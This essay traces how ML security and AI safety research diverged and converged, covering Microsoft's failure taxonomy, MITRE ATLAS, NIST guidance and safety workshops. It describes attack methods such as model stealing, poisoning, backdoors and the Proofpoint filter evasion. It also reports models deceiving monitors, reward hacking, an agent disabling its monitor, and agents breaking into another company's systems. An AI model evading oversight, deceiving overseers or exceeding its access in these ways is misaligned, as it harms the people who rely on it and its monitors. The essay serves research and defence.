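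The eleven intentional failures include altered inputs, poisoned data, backdoors and several ways of stealing a model or the data behind it. In seven of them, the attacker does not break into anything in the traditional sense. For example, researchers copied a credit-risk model in less than ten minutes by sending it 1,150 ordinary queries. A security team that looks only for unauthorised access would miss this kind of attack, which is a good reason to list such attacks separately.

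Kumar and colleagues recorded whether each intentional failure compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability (the three things security engineers traditionally protect) and usually how much the attacker has to know. For each unintentional failure, they recorded only that it compromises the "safety of the system". They reported that Microsoft's machine learning engineers now had a threat model to apply before release and its incident responders had a standard way to classify flaws.

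The taxonomy divides failures by whether a person meant the system to fail. An optimiser exploiting a flawed objective therefore counts as an unintentional failure, even though it searches for weaknesses much as an attacker does. A misaligned model fits neither category, because nobody would have attacked the system, yet its failure would serve a purpose. The taxonomy has no entry for deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues had described five months earlier.

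### Twenty-eight organisations

Microsoft researchers then asked how well companies were protecting their models. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, including banks, hospitals and government bodies. All 28 said AI security mattered to their business, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

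Of the 25 organizations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently by adding three government bodies that gave no usable answer to both numbers.

The interviewers also asked which single attack would do the most damage.

| Attack | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | 10 |
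| Theft of the model | 6 |
| Recovery of private information from the model | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Discovery of whose records the model was trained on | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |

These counts add up to 29, so one must be wrong. Kumar and colleagues thought that people feared poisoning because they remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse in 2016. Only two organisations chose adversarial examples, despite the thousands of papers about them, and none chose adversarial objects in the physical world. This supports Gilmer's complaint that researchers had chosen their attacks without asking who needed protection. It doesn't show that altered road signs are harmless, because few of these organisations made cars or drones.

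One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". LeCun and Ng had said much the same about misaligned machines. Many analysts also assumed that popular software such as TensorFlow was already secure because a large company had released it.

The sample left out startups, and 22 of the 28 organisations were in security-sensitive fields, so the wider industry was probably less prepared. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a later study of 72 practitioners that also found little awareness of these threats, because practitioners prioritised getting the product to work.

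Kumar and colleagues proposed to adapt the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices that Microsoft created after a worm called Code Red exploited a one-line error in its server software in 2001. Microsoft stopped writing new software for two months to fix known security bugs. Windows Vista had 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities than its predecessor, Windows XP. Kumar and colleagues said that these practices do not remove every flaw, and that thinking in these terms "allows for imperfect solutions to exist". The security profession assumed an intelligent opponent but measured success by counting flaws. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, by contrast, demanded no successful attacks, and Coral demanded a positive argument that a system cannot fail.

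They also asked for a public collection of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of one that security analysts already used.

### Inside the Threat Matrix

That collection was ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour kept by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. It divides an attack into tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage (such as getting into a network), and lists techniques for achieving each one. Analysts use it to describe a break-in and to check which steps they could detect.

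In October 2020 MITRE and Microsoft released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in the same format. According to MITRE, the other contributors were Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, Deep Instinct, Two Six Labs, PricewaterhouseCoopers, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, the University of Toronto, Cardiff University and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced the Matrix and described securing machine learning as "an infosec problem". Microsoft wanted analysts to use the Matrix without having to learn a new framework. It had also found that attackers combined ordinary methods, such as phishing, with methods specific to machine learning.

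One of the cases in the Matrix's *Case Studies Page* is an attack on Proofpoint, a company that filters email. Security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers began their reconnaissance by collecting emails with the scores that Proofpoint's system had written into the headers. They then trained a copy of the model on this data and searched for inputs that fooled the copy, which they could do without sending anything to Proofpoint. They used what they had learned to write malicious emails that the real system scored as safe.

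The scores in the headers gave the attackers the sort of clue that Yudkowsky had described in password checkers. The flaw received a number in the public register of software vulnerabilities and later an entry in AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities. Engineers elsewhere could look it up and check whether their own products leaked scores, which is harder to do with an attack described only in an academic paper.

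In another case, Microsoft's red team used a valid account to find the model file and training data of an internal Azure service. With these it could prepare adversarial examples offline and submit them to the live service. Attackers do sometimes have the white-box knowledge that many academic papers assume, but here the red team got it through ordinary access to files.

Microsoft said that attacks on commercial systems had increased notably over four years, but it gave no figures. The case studies offer little evidence of this. Researchers carried out five of the eleven on the page, and companies' own red teams carried out three. Only the other three involved people who appear to have meant harm: the Twitter users who corrupted Tay, somebody who uploaded altered malware to a shared database, and fraudsters who fed fake video to a face recogniser. None of these three descriptions mentions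 gradients, which is consistent with what Apruzzese and colleagues found among phishers in 2022. One case, a badly configured account at Clearview AI, involved no attack on machine learning.

MITRE renamed the Matrix in 2021. MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* page gives the new name as ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems).

### Government programmes

In October 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft taxonomy of machine learning security, written with MITRE staff. It classified attacks, defences and consequences, and tried to standardise the field's terms.

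In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a research programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). Earlier defences had often worked against one kind of attack. DARPA wanted GARD to produce defences against many kinds at once, a theory of why models are vulnerable, and a realistic way to test them. In 2021 GARD researchers released some of their tools, including a platform for repeatable tests and a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real scenes. IARPA's TrojAI programme dealt with backdoors during the same years.

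The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence, published its final report in March 2021. It found that attacks on commercial machine learning were already happening and that developers had mostly treated security as an afterthought. As evidence, it cited the Microsoft interviews, in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools. The interviews had been published about a year earlier, with a caution that the sample might not be representative. The commission recommended a national framework for AI assurance and dedicated red teams to try to break government systems.

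*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which grew out of the Commission's work, also used the Microsoft taxonomy. It gave government readers the same division between attacks, in which every adversary is human, and unintentional failures, which include reward hacking, side effects and distribution shift.

### Whether leaving out the model was a mistake

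The people working on these projects took several methods from the adversarial framing. They specified what an attacker wants and knows, recorded incidents in a common format, and paid people to attack systems before release. They did not consider that the model itself might be the adversary.

This can be defended as sensible scoping. Kumar and colleagues stated that their interview study covered only malicious attackers, not reward hacking or distribution shift. In MITRE's launch interview, Mikel Rodriguez, who directed its AI and autonomy centre, said there would be "plenty of big problems ahead" that the Matrix did not address. He thought that people who try to imagine every possible threat "never get anywhere", and that analysts should work with real incidents. In 2020 there were no reports of a deployed model working against its overseers, so the Matrix had no such case to include. Its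 intended readers already thought poisoned data was futuristic, and an entry on such a model might have lost their attention.

But the list of exclusions included reward hacking and not models with hidden aims, which may never have been considered. In the same interview, MITRE's chief futurist, Charles Clancy, said that the risks of AI were "often overstated", and recalled a power industry saying that squirrels are the electric grid's most dangerous adversaries. This was a judgement about how likely the danger was as well as a decision about scope.

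The submission rules were a further difficulty because they required contributors to describe an attack on a commercial system in production, so the catalogue could list a threat only after somebody had carried it out. That is reasonable for email filters, where a company can recover from a successful attack, but it works badly for failures that are hard to reverse, which were the subject of Yudkowsky's argument. The rule was looser in practice, since red-team exercises counted. A laboratory could in principle have demonstrated a misaligned model in a similar exercise, but the format had no place for failures that no attacker had caused.

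Treating the model as trusted also affects what defenders build. In the Azure case, their task is to keep outsiders away from the model and its data. An AI agent that already has an account, a set of tools and permission to use them is more like an employee, and defences against outsiders do little to restrain it. Few companies ran such agents in 2020, so the omission mattered little then. It began to matter when companies gave models these powers but still treated a list of outside attacks as a complete account of AI security.

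### ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy in 2026

ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes a version with 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the latest phase of one project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now publishes updates every month. It also added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK in October 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026).

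MITRE now grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The grades resolve much of the doubt about the early case studies, because readers can distinguish real attacks from experiments. They also contradict the security vendor Akto's claim to customers that every technique in ATLAS traces to something that actually happened.

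Many of the new entries concern agents. For example, an attacker might plant false information in an agent's memory or steal passwords from its settings. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, to find the techniques adversaries rely on most. In these entries, the adversary is still someone other than the agent, which is either a target or a tool.

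NIST replaced its 2019 draft with a series of reports that it has revised several times. The newest draft (NIST, 2026) focuses on attacks on agents. NIST released it on November 9 and is accepting comments until December 18. The draft uses "super intelligence", or SI, where NIST used to write AI, but it still sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, as Biggio and Roli did. In June, NIST published a proof based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems and used it to argue that developers should keep monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

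Failures without an attacker have entered government guidance by another route. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures, when neither the operator nor any "adversarial source" told it to. The NSA and CISA are among the main US bodies for computer security, so the profession has now accepted a case that its 2020 catalogues left out.

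The ten practices are voluntary and build on NIST's existing guidance for ordinary security incidents. They include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, protecting the monitors, keeping evidence, and strengthening containment before work resumes. They are the best evidence for the scoping view, since security specialists could extend familiar methods once there were incidents to study. They also show the harm in waiting for incidents, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems three months earlier.

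The definition does not specify why the agent acted. It covers both an agent that misread its instructions and one that was pursuing a hidden goal, so a security team can respond without first settling whether the model is misaligned. But the team still has to rule out an outside attacker. If an agent has switched off its monitor, investigators must check whether somebody planted an instruction in its memory or in a web page it read, and to do that they need to know the kinds of attacks that ATLAS lists.

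## Separate workshops for safety and for security, 2016 to 2022

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers mostly presented work on AI safety and work on machine learning security at different meetings. Many of these were workshops, short events that researchers run independently alongside a large conference. The organisers decide which problems belong together when they write the call for papers, recruit reviewers and invite speakers.

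### Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild

At first the two subjects shared a workshop. In June 2016, the month that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, one of its authors, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, ran a workshop at ICML called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. His five co-organisers included two researchers from MIRI. In the call for papers, *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), the organisers asked how a system could stay reliable when it met "novel and potentially adversarial" inputs and how to keep AI systems "robust and beneficial in the long run", but they did not ask contributors to describe an attacker.

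The workshop ran again that December at NIPS (now NeurIPS). Steinhardt added a question about deploying autonomous systems at a scale people could no longer monitor. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge, co-sponsored the event. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* reports 29 papers and says that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field". For the 2017 edition, ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* includes security among the fields the organisers hoped to bring together and lists adversaries first among the things a system should withstand.

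### Two programmes on consecutive days

NIPS held separate workshops on security and safety in Long Beach, California, in December 2017. *Machine Learning and Computer Security* took place on a Friday, and *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* took place the next day. Jacob Steinhardt helped to organise both.

The organisers of the Machine Learning and Security workshop thought that machine learning lacked the well-defined attack models and proofs of ordinary computer security. Attackers could attack a learning system in many ways, the origin of its data was hard to trace, and there were no suitable formal definitions of security. In the *Call for Papers*, the organisers told contributors to explain how their work related to security, "for instance by describing an attack model". The programme had seven invited talks, four contributed talks and a demonstration, starting with fraud and intrusion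 detection in practice and ending with formal verification. The prize for best attack went to *BadNets*, and the prize for best defence went to a method by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong with a mathematical guarantee. No talk had alignment in its title. The closest to that subject was a talk on international security by Allan Dafoe, who had joined Russell the year before in defending concern about existential risk.

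The alignment organisers began with agents that hack their reward functions, and compared them to people with bad incentives. They wanted work on learning what people value, building reliable systems, and coping with the limits of machines and their users. They mentioned adversarial data and adversarial training only as examples under reliability. Only one of the ten talks NeurIPS lists had an adversary in its title. The others included Christiano on learning from human feedback, Jan Leike of DeepMind on learning reward functions, and Satinder Singh on side effects. The day ended with a discussion of open problems in alignment.

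Ian Goodfellow gave the talk about adversaries, a day after speaking at the security workshop on defending against adversarial examples. In his slides for it, *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* (Goodfellow, 2017), he told the alignment researchers that anyone who wants alignment to guarantee safety probably has to solve adversarial robustness first. He suggested thinking of object recognition as learning "human preferences about how to categorize images". On that view, a learned estimate of what people want is in the same position as a classifier under attack when a system maximises it. He added that many alignment proposals need an agent to know when it is unsure, citing work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the workshop's organisers. But classifiers are often more confident about adversarial examples than about ordinary images they classify correctly.

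Goodfellow presented two recent defences as progress, but Athalye and colleagues broke one of them, thermometer encoding, in 2018. His closing advice has held up better. He said that small changes within a norm ball were not the real problem, and that researchers working on alignment should study the inputs a reward maximiser will reach. This amounts to a threat model for an optimiser that exploits flaws, and neither workshop had asked contributors for one.

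### Safety workshops in 2019

SafeAI began at AAAI in January 2019 and AISafety at IJCAI that August, with several organisers in common. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, who helped organise AISafety, argued with Rossi in LeCun's Facebook thread a month later. The two workshops' lists of topics for 2019 were nearly identical. Both included the safety of AGI, corrigibility (a system's willingness to accept correction), and four of the five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, leaving out safe exploration. Neither list included adversarial attacks.

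Researchers submitted papers about attacks anyway. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* (2019) lists a session on adversarial machine learning alongside one on AGI safety, and judging by their titles, four of the 21 papers dealt with attacks on learning systems. One of the four, an IBM paper on detecting backdoors, won the best paper prize, according to CSER's *SafeAI 2019*. AAAI 2019 also had a separate workshop on dependable and secure machine learning, whose organisers warned that connecting machine learning software to networks exposes it to attack.

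The organisers of SafeML, a workshop held at ICLR in May 2019, tried hardest to mix the two groups. According to ICLR, they wanted to bring together researchers working on near-term and long-term safety. SafeML's published list of reviewers included Carlini, Goodfellow and Athalye, as well as Christiano, Leike and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Berkeley.

About 100 people attended the ICLR Safe ML workshop. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, counted 35 accepted papers, of which 14 were about adversarial examples and five were about long-term safety. She attributed the imbalance to the submissions, since half of the near-term ones were about adversarial examples. As she describes them, none of the five long-term papers had a human attacker. In one, David Krueger and colleagues showed that a learning system may change its circumstances to make its task easier. For example,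 a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could make the prediction easier by waking the owner early.

The panels also discussed what the two groups could learn from each other. Krakovna reports the same comparison between reward hacking and adversarial examples that Goodfellow had made in 2017. Someone cautioned that even if the problems are similar, solutions to one may not work for the other. The panel on priorities asked for better cybersecurity and for adversarial examples with realistic threat models, which Gilmer and colleagues had also asked for the year before.

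### Security workshops and a conference

The security field had an older workshop, AISec, first held in 2008 with one of the main computer security conferences, according to dblp's *1st AISecCCS 2008* (2008). Its first programme already included a paper on open problems in the security of learning. By 2017 Battista Biggio was an organiser. The call from AISec (2017) covers adversarial learning, spam, phishing, malware, fraud and privacy, and does not mention alignment. At the 2018 meeting Nicolas Papernot examined threats to machine learning using Saltzer and Schroeder's classic design principles for computer security, according to ACM's *AISec Proceedings* (2018). AISec (2026) held its nineteenth edition in November.

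IEEE's *1st Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2018) was mainly for people who wanted to use deep learning to catch malware, botnets and fraud. Judging by their titles, only about a third of its 21 papers were about attacks on learning systems, but these attracted much of the attention. Carlini and Wagner won best paper for an attack on speech recognition, and Goodfellow, who was on the steering committee, gave one of the three keynotes.

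Steinhardt, Papernot and three others organised another security workshop at NeurIPS in 2018. According to NeurIPS's *Workshop on Security in Machine Learning*, they blamed part of the problem on algorithms designed for "benign environments", where training and test data come from the same source. They also complained that most work so far had considered only a few threat models.

The organisers of ICML's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2019) hoped to agree on a rigorous way to formulate attacks. They invited work on misuse of AI but not on alignment. The workshop's posters nevertheless included *Adversarial Policies*, which Russell co-wrote, and a paper by Steinhardt and two others on poisoned training data. In May 2022, Papernot announced a full conference, SaTML, in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*. He and his co-chair, Patrick McDaniel, wanted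 a "unified, coherent scientific community" for trustworthy machine learning. They listed attacks, defences, privacy, fairness and interpretability, but not alignment.

### The ML Safety Workshop

In 2022 safety researchers again made adversaries one of their main topics. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* defined robustness as "designing systems to be resistant to adversaries" and also invited work on trojans, alignment and cyberdefence. These areas came from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini, Steinhardt and John Schulman.

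The organisers of the 2022 safety workshop believed it was the first at a top machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. That may be right, since the earlier organisers had invited work on AGI or alignment without naming human extinction. Half of the $100,000 in prizes was for researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk and engaged with existing arguments about it. In 2017, the security organisers had wanted an attack model from each contributor.

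| Year | Venue | Stated scope | Adversarial attacks | Long-term alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring | Invited | Implied by "beneficial in the long run" |
| 2017 | Aligned AI, NIPS | Learning values, reliability, human and machine limits | Invited, under reliability | Invited |
| 2019 | SafeAI, AAAI | Safety engineering, ethics and law | Not listed | Invited |
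| 2019 | AISafety, IJCAI | Safety of present and future AI | Not listed | Invited |
| 2019 | SafeML, ICLR | Specification, robustness, assurance | Implied by "worst-case robustness" | Invited |
| 2022 | ML Safety, NeurIPS | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety | Invited | Invited, with prizes |
| 2017 | AISec, CCS | AI for security and privacy, and attacks on it | Invited | Not listed |
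| 2017 | Machine Learning and Computer Security, NIPS | Foundations of secure machine learning | Invited | Not listed |
| 2018 | Deep Learning and Security, IEEE S&P | Deep learning for computer security | Invited | Not listed |
| 2019 | Security and Privacy of Machine Learning, ICML | Attacks, defences, privacy | Invited | Not listed |
| 2023, announced 2022 | SaTML, IEEE | Vulnerabilities and trustworthiness | Invited | Not listed |

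The calls for papers left their lists of topics open, so reviewers would not necessarily have rejected a paper on an unlisted topic. Even so, safety organisers usually invited some work on attacks, while security organisers did not ask for work on alignment.

### What the division did

A few people accounted for much of the overlap between the safety and security workshops. Steinhardt organised workshops of both kinds, and Goodfellow spoke at both. Carlini reviewed for SafeML in the same year that he spoke at the second IEEE Deep Learning and Security workshop. Bo Li, an organiser of the 2017 security workshop, sat on a panel at the ML Safety Workshop (NeurIPS, *Panel Discussion*, 2022). Hendrycks notes in *ML Safety* that he did his PhD under Steinhardt and Dawn Song, another organiser of the 2017 security workshop.

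The safety and security workshops had mostly different reviewers. Thirty-three people organised AISec in 2017 or served on its committee. Five of them also helped to run or review for the Deep Learning and Security workshop in 2018, but only Carlini is among SafeML's 44 listed reviewers for 2019. The security workshop at NIPS had more overlap, sharing two of its 13 committee members, Carlini and Steinhardt, with SafeML. So part of the separation was probably between security conferences and machine learning conferences, whatever the topic. These are small numbers from single years, and a study of citations and co-authorship would be a much better measure.

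The calls for papers also set different standards. A researcher with a new attack on image classifiers could have sent it to SafeAI, SafeML or the ICML security workshop within six months. Under the 2017 security rules, they would have had to explain its relevance to security. The safety organisers set no such condition, which made it easier to submit work with no plausible attacker, a habit Gilmer and colleagues had criticised. The security rule would have been hard to apply to Krueger's robot, because that case involves no attacker. The rule's effect is hard to judge, because a call shows what organisers wanted but not what reviewers rejected. Security researchers also had trouble meeting their own standard. The organisers of ICLR's 2020 workshop *Towards Trustworthy ML* admitted that much of the work was mathematically convenient but "hard to translate" to real threats.

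Safety and security researchers may have missed some of each other's work. The *Related Workshops* list from BANDS, a 2023 workshop on backdoors, includes eight earlier events, nearly all on security. It omits the ML Safety Workshop and SafeAI, even though SafeAI's first best paper was about detecting backdoors. The separation was never complete, since one listed workshop, held at ICLR in 2021, had both "security" and "safety" in its title. At NeurIPS in 2022, the organisers of TSRML, a workshop on socially responsible machine learning, distinguished their subject by saying that attacks belonged in workshops on adversarial robustness.

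### A line drawn by intention

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) try to settle the vocabulary by defining safety as avoiding unintended harm, and security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. They put adversarial robustness under security and robustness to natural distribution shift under safety. A chatbot that gives a patient wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data is a safety failure, while one that somebody tricks into writing malicious code is a security failure. They acknowledge that other researchers count adversarial robustness as part of safety, citing *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* as an example. They also quote a 2024 paper in which Qi and colleagues judged, without measuring it, that the two fields had "developed somewhat separately".

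They explain the distinction with a message that Alice sends to Bob. To catch accidental errors, she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob computes it again on arrival. With a 16-bit checksum, a message scrambled at random gets through about once in 65,536 times. But if Eve wants to change the message, she can get her version through every time, because she can compute the right checksum for it. Alice therefore needs a code that depends on a secret key. Without the key, Eve can only guess, and her chance of guessing a 16-bit code is one in 65,536.

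The example works well for noise and for human attackers, but it fits a misaligned model badly. Lin and colleagues assign misaligned objectives to safety because nobody intended harm. The checksum, though, fails because Eve knows how Bob checks and can adapt, whatever her motives. A model that understood its overseers' tests could do the same, so a definition based on human intention would assign the problem to safety, whose tools in this analogy are made for random errors. Lin and colleagues partly address this when they ask for shutdown mechanisms that resist tampering, but they have only tampering by attackers in mind.

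## Unsolved Problems in ML Safety (2021): adversaries return to the safety agenda

Lin and colleagues sorted failures by whether anybody intended harm, but in September 2021 *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) had put human attackers, faulty objectives and deceptive models into one agenda for machine learning research. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, two of the four researchers who wrote it, had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Nicholas Carlini had helped to break some thirty defences against adversarial examples, and Dan Hendrycks had helped to build ImageNet-C, the collection of corrupted photographs.

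"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" divides safety research into four areas. Robustness means withstanding hazards, and monitoring means detecting them. Alignment means giving systems good objectives that they pursue safely. Systemic safety means reducing dangers in the software and institutions around a system.

### Adversaries in all four areas

In their section on robustness, Hendrycks and colleagues discussed attackers alongside "Black Swans", rare events such as the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading wiped a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. Citing Gilmer and colleagues, they advised researchers not to concentrate on norm-bounded perturbations, and asked for defences against visible changes and against attacks not specified in advance. They also listed advantages that defenders had neglected. A self-driving car has several cameras, so its designers can check for inconsistencies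 between them, and a company that keeps its model private can limit how often outsiders query it.

In its section on monitoring, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" described two kinds of hidden behaviour. The first is trojans, which attackers plant in a model. Hendrycks and colleagues called for contests between people who plant trojans and people who look for them, and the Trojan Detection Challenge followed in 2022. The second kind is deception that a model learns without anyone planting it. A model trained to win people's approval might learn to deceive them because deception wins more approval. As precedents, the paper gave Volkswagen's evasion of emissions tests and an experiment on digital organisms, which evolved to "play dead" while the experimenter was monitoring them and behaved differently afterwards. The organisms are the closer precedent, because people designed Volkswagen's cheating.

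"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" discusses reward hacking, in which an optimiser exploits flaws in its objective, under alignment and calls it "proxy gaming". Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that networks which stand in for human values "must become more adversarially robust", because other systems will search them for errors. Goodfellow had made the same point to alignment researchers in 2017. Hendrycks and colleagues presented it to machine learning researchers, giving them a reason to study robustness that did not depend on a threat from criminals.

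Under systemic safety, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposed using machine learning for cyberdefence. Even a well-behaved model is dangerous if somebody takes over the computer that runs it. The paper also said that models able to write code might one day let unskilled people carry out attacks. It recommended building systems that detect intruders and find and patch software flaws, and choosing techniques that are clearly defensive.

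An appendix to the paper treats "adversaries and deception" as a single hazard, which may come from "a person, system, or force". The paper lists six of its 12 problems as helping against this hazard, with at least one in each area. The definition is broad enough to cover all three of the adversaries that earlier writers had conflated, but a defence against one may be useless against another. For example, a limit on queries hampers an outside attacker but is impractical for a system in training, which consults its reward model constantly.

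### Changes since 2016

| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) | "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Renamed proxy gaming, and tied to adversarial robustness |
| Negative side effects | Renamed unintended consequences, and widened to include harms such as addictive feeds |
| Distribution shift | Expanded into rare events, anomaly detection and calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy) |
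| Scalable oversight | No heading; a few related ideas, such as checking claims that people cannot check quickly |
| Safe exploration | No heading; a brief call for systems that obey constraints and prefer reversible actions |
| Security and abuse, named as related problems | Brought in as adversarial robustness, trojans, detection of malicious use, and cyberdefence |
| Not listed | Honest outputs, unexpected capabilities, learning human values, moral philosophy, forecasting for decision-makers |

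The two problems that lost their headings both came from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Hendrycks explained in the *Alignment Newsletter* that most machine learning researchers did not work on reinforcement learning, and that researchers could often study the relevant problems better outside gridworlds. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, prompted the interest in unexpected capabilities because its larger versions could do arithmetic that nobody had explicitly taught them. Privacy, fairness and policy stayed outside the agenda, as they had in 2016.

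Amodei and colleagues had already written in 2016 that a learner has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, but they used the idea to explain one kind of accident. In 2021, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" used it to connect alignment to adversarial robustness, a subject on which researchers had published thousands of papers.

### How the agenda addressed machine learning researchers

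Hendrycks and colleagues supported their case with examples from ordinary engineering. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. The internet's designers had not planned for security, and decades of patches had not made up for it. Boeing had cut corners on the 737 MAX to keep pace with a competitor, and two crashes killed 346 people. Even experts need time to find mistakes, and they took years to notice the flaw in a published proof of the four-colour theorem.

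They also gave researchers things to measure, such as accuracy on extreme events, the share of trojans detected and the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. An appendix scores each problem from one to three for importance, neglect and tractability. Adversarial robustness got two for importance but one for neglect, because it was among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Proxy gaming and hidden behaviour got three for importance, and cyberdefence got three for both neglect and tractability.

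"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" pictures its four areas as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others cover, and calls this picture highly simplified. If four independent layers each stopped 90% of failures, only one failure in 10,000 would get through. This is a good argument about accidents, but an adversary who can examine all four layers will look for a place where the holes line up. Coral makes the same objection to hiding seven keys in seven places.

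"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" never used the term "AGI". Hendrycks said in the newsletter that this was deliberate, because research that concerns only AGI is "a nonstarter" for most academics. The paper left existential risk implicit or used the term "permanent catastrophe" instead. Hendrycks wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and thought interesting problems and prestige would attract them but philosophical arguments would not. He also asked alignment researchers to stop sneering at people whose work helps with present problems as well as future ones.

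This was probably a sound strategy, but it makes the agenda's success harder to interpret. A researcher who took up trojans or robustness after reading it might never have encountered the lead author's main reason for proposing those problems.

### Existential risk in the open

Hendrycks soon stated that reason. In June 2022 he and Mantas Mazeika published *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which used a formula from the study of industrial hazards:

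$$\text{Risk}=\frac{\text{Hazard}\times\text{Exposure}\times\text{Vulnerability}}{\text{Ability to cope}}$$

The owner of a chemical plant can reduce hazard by using safer chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika matched these three terms, which form the formula's numerator, to their areas of research. Alignment makes the model less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability, while systemic safety can affect all three. If people lose control of a powerful system, their ability to cope, which is the denominator, may be zero, and the risk then has no limit. The formula is useful as a checklist, but it can't rank irreversible dangers because it would make all of them infinitely bad, however unlikely they are.

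They measured reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has

$$k=-\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. If catastrophes arrive at random at a steady rate, each extra nine makes civilisation last ten times longer on average. By this measure, robust image classifiers have barely started. The network of Mądry and colleagues, at 44.04% under attack, has 0.25 nines. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, published seven years later, has 0.58 under attack and 1.2 on unaltered images.

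Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed making adversarial behaviour harder, rather than demanding perfect security, both for people and for "hypothetical strong AI optimizers", as military and security engineers do with powerful opponents. Suppose a system earns 8 points for doing its task properly and 10 for fooling the network that scores it. If finding a way to fool the network takes effort equivalent to 3 points, doing the task is the better choice. Partial robustness is therefore useful under this approach, though it was not under Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's standard of zero successful attacks. But a more capable optimiser will find the same trick with less effort, so a defence that deters one system may not deter its successor.

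*Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), a series of five essays, made the wider case to people who already worried about existential risk. It urged them to follow the habits of machine learning research, avoid speeding up AI in general, and attend to institutions as well as models. The fifth essay, which Hendrycks co-wrote, revisited most of the 2021 problems and said that many academics would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. It raised the importance of adversarial robustness from two to three, arguing that a safe superintelligence would need to be very reliable. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside later put catastrophic risk in the title of a paper, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023).

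### Whether robustness work serves alignment

Some alignment researchers remained unimpressed. One recalled rooms full of conference posters about norm-bounded attacks, nearly all claiming to help safety or alignment, and thought nearly all of those claims were wrong. A classifier that mislabels an altered image of a cat is not carrying out a plan, so making it robust seems to teach researchers little about a model that deceives people on purpose.

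The fifth essay lists several such objections, with a note that its authors did not agree with all of them. One is that methods for images had transferred poorly to text. Another is that most trojans only switched one label for another, while a real hidden plan might be more complex or stored differently. A third is that a main model and the helper that grades it might collude, in which case making the helper harder to fool would achieve nothing.

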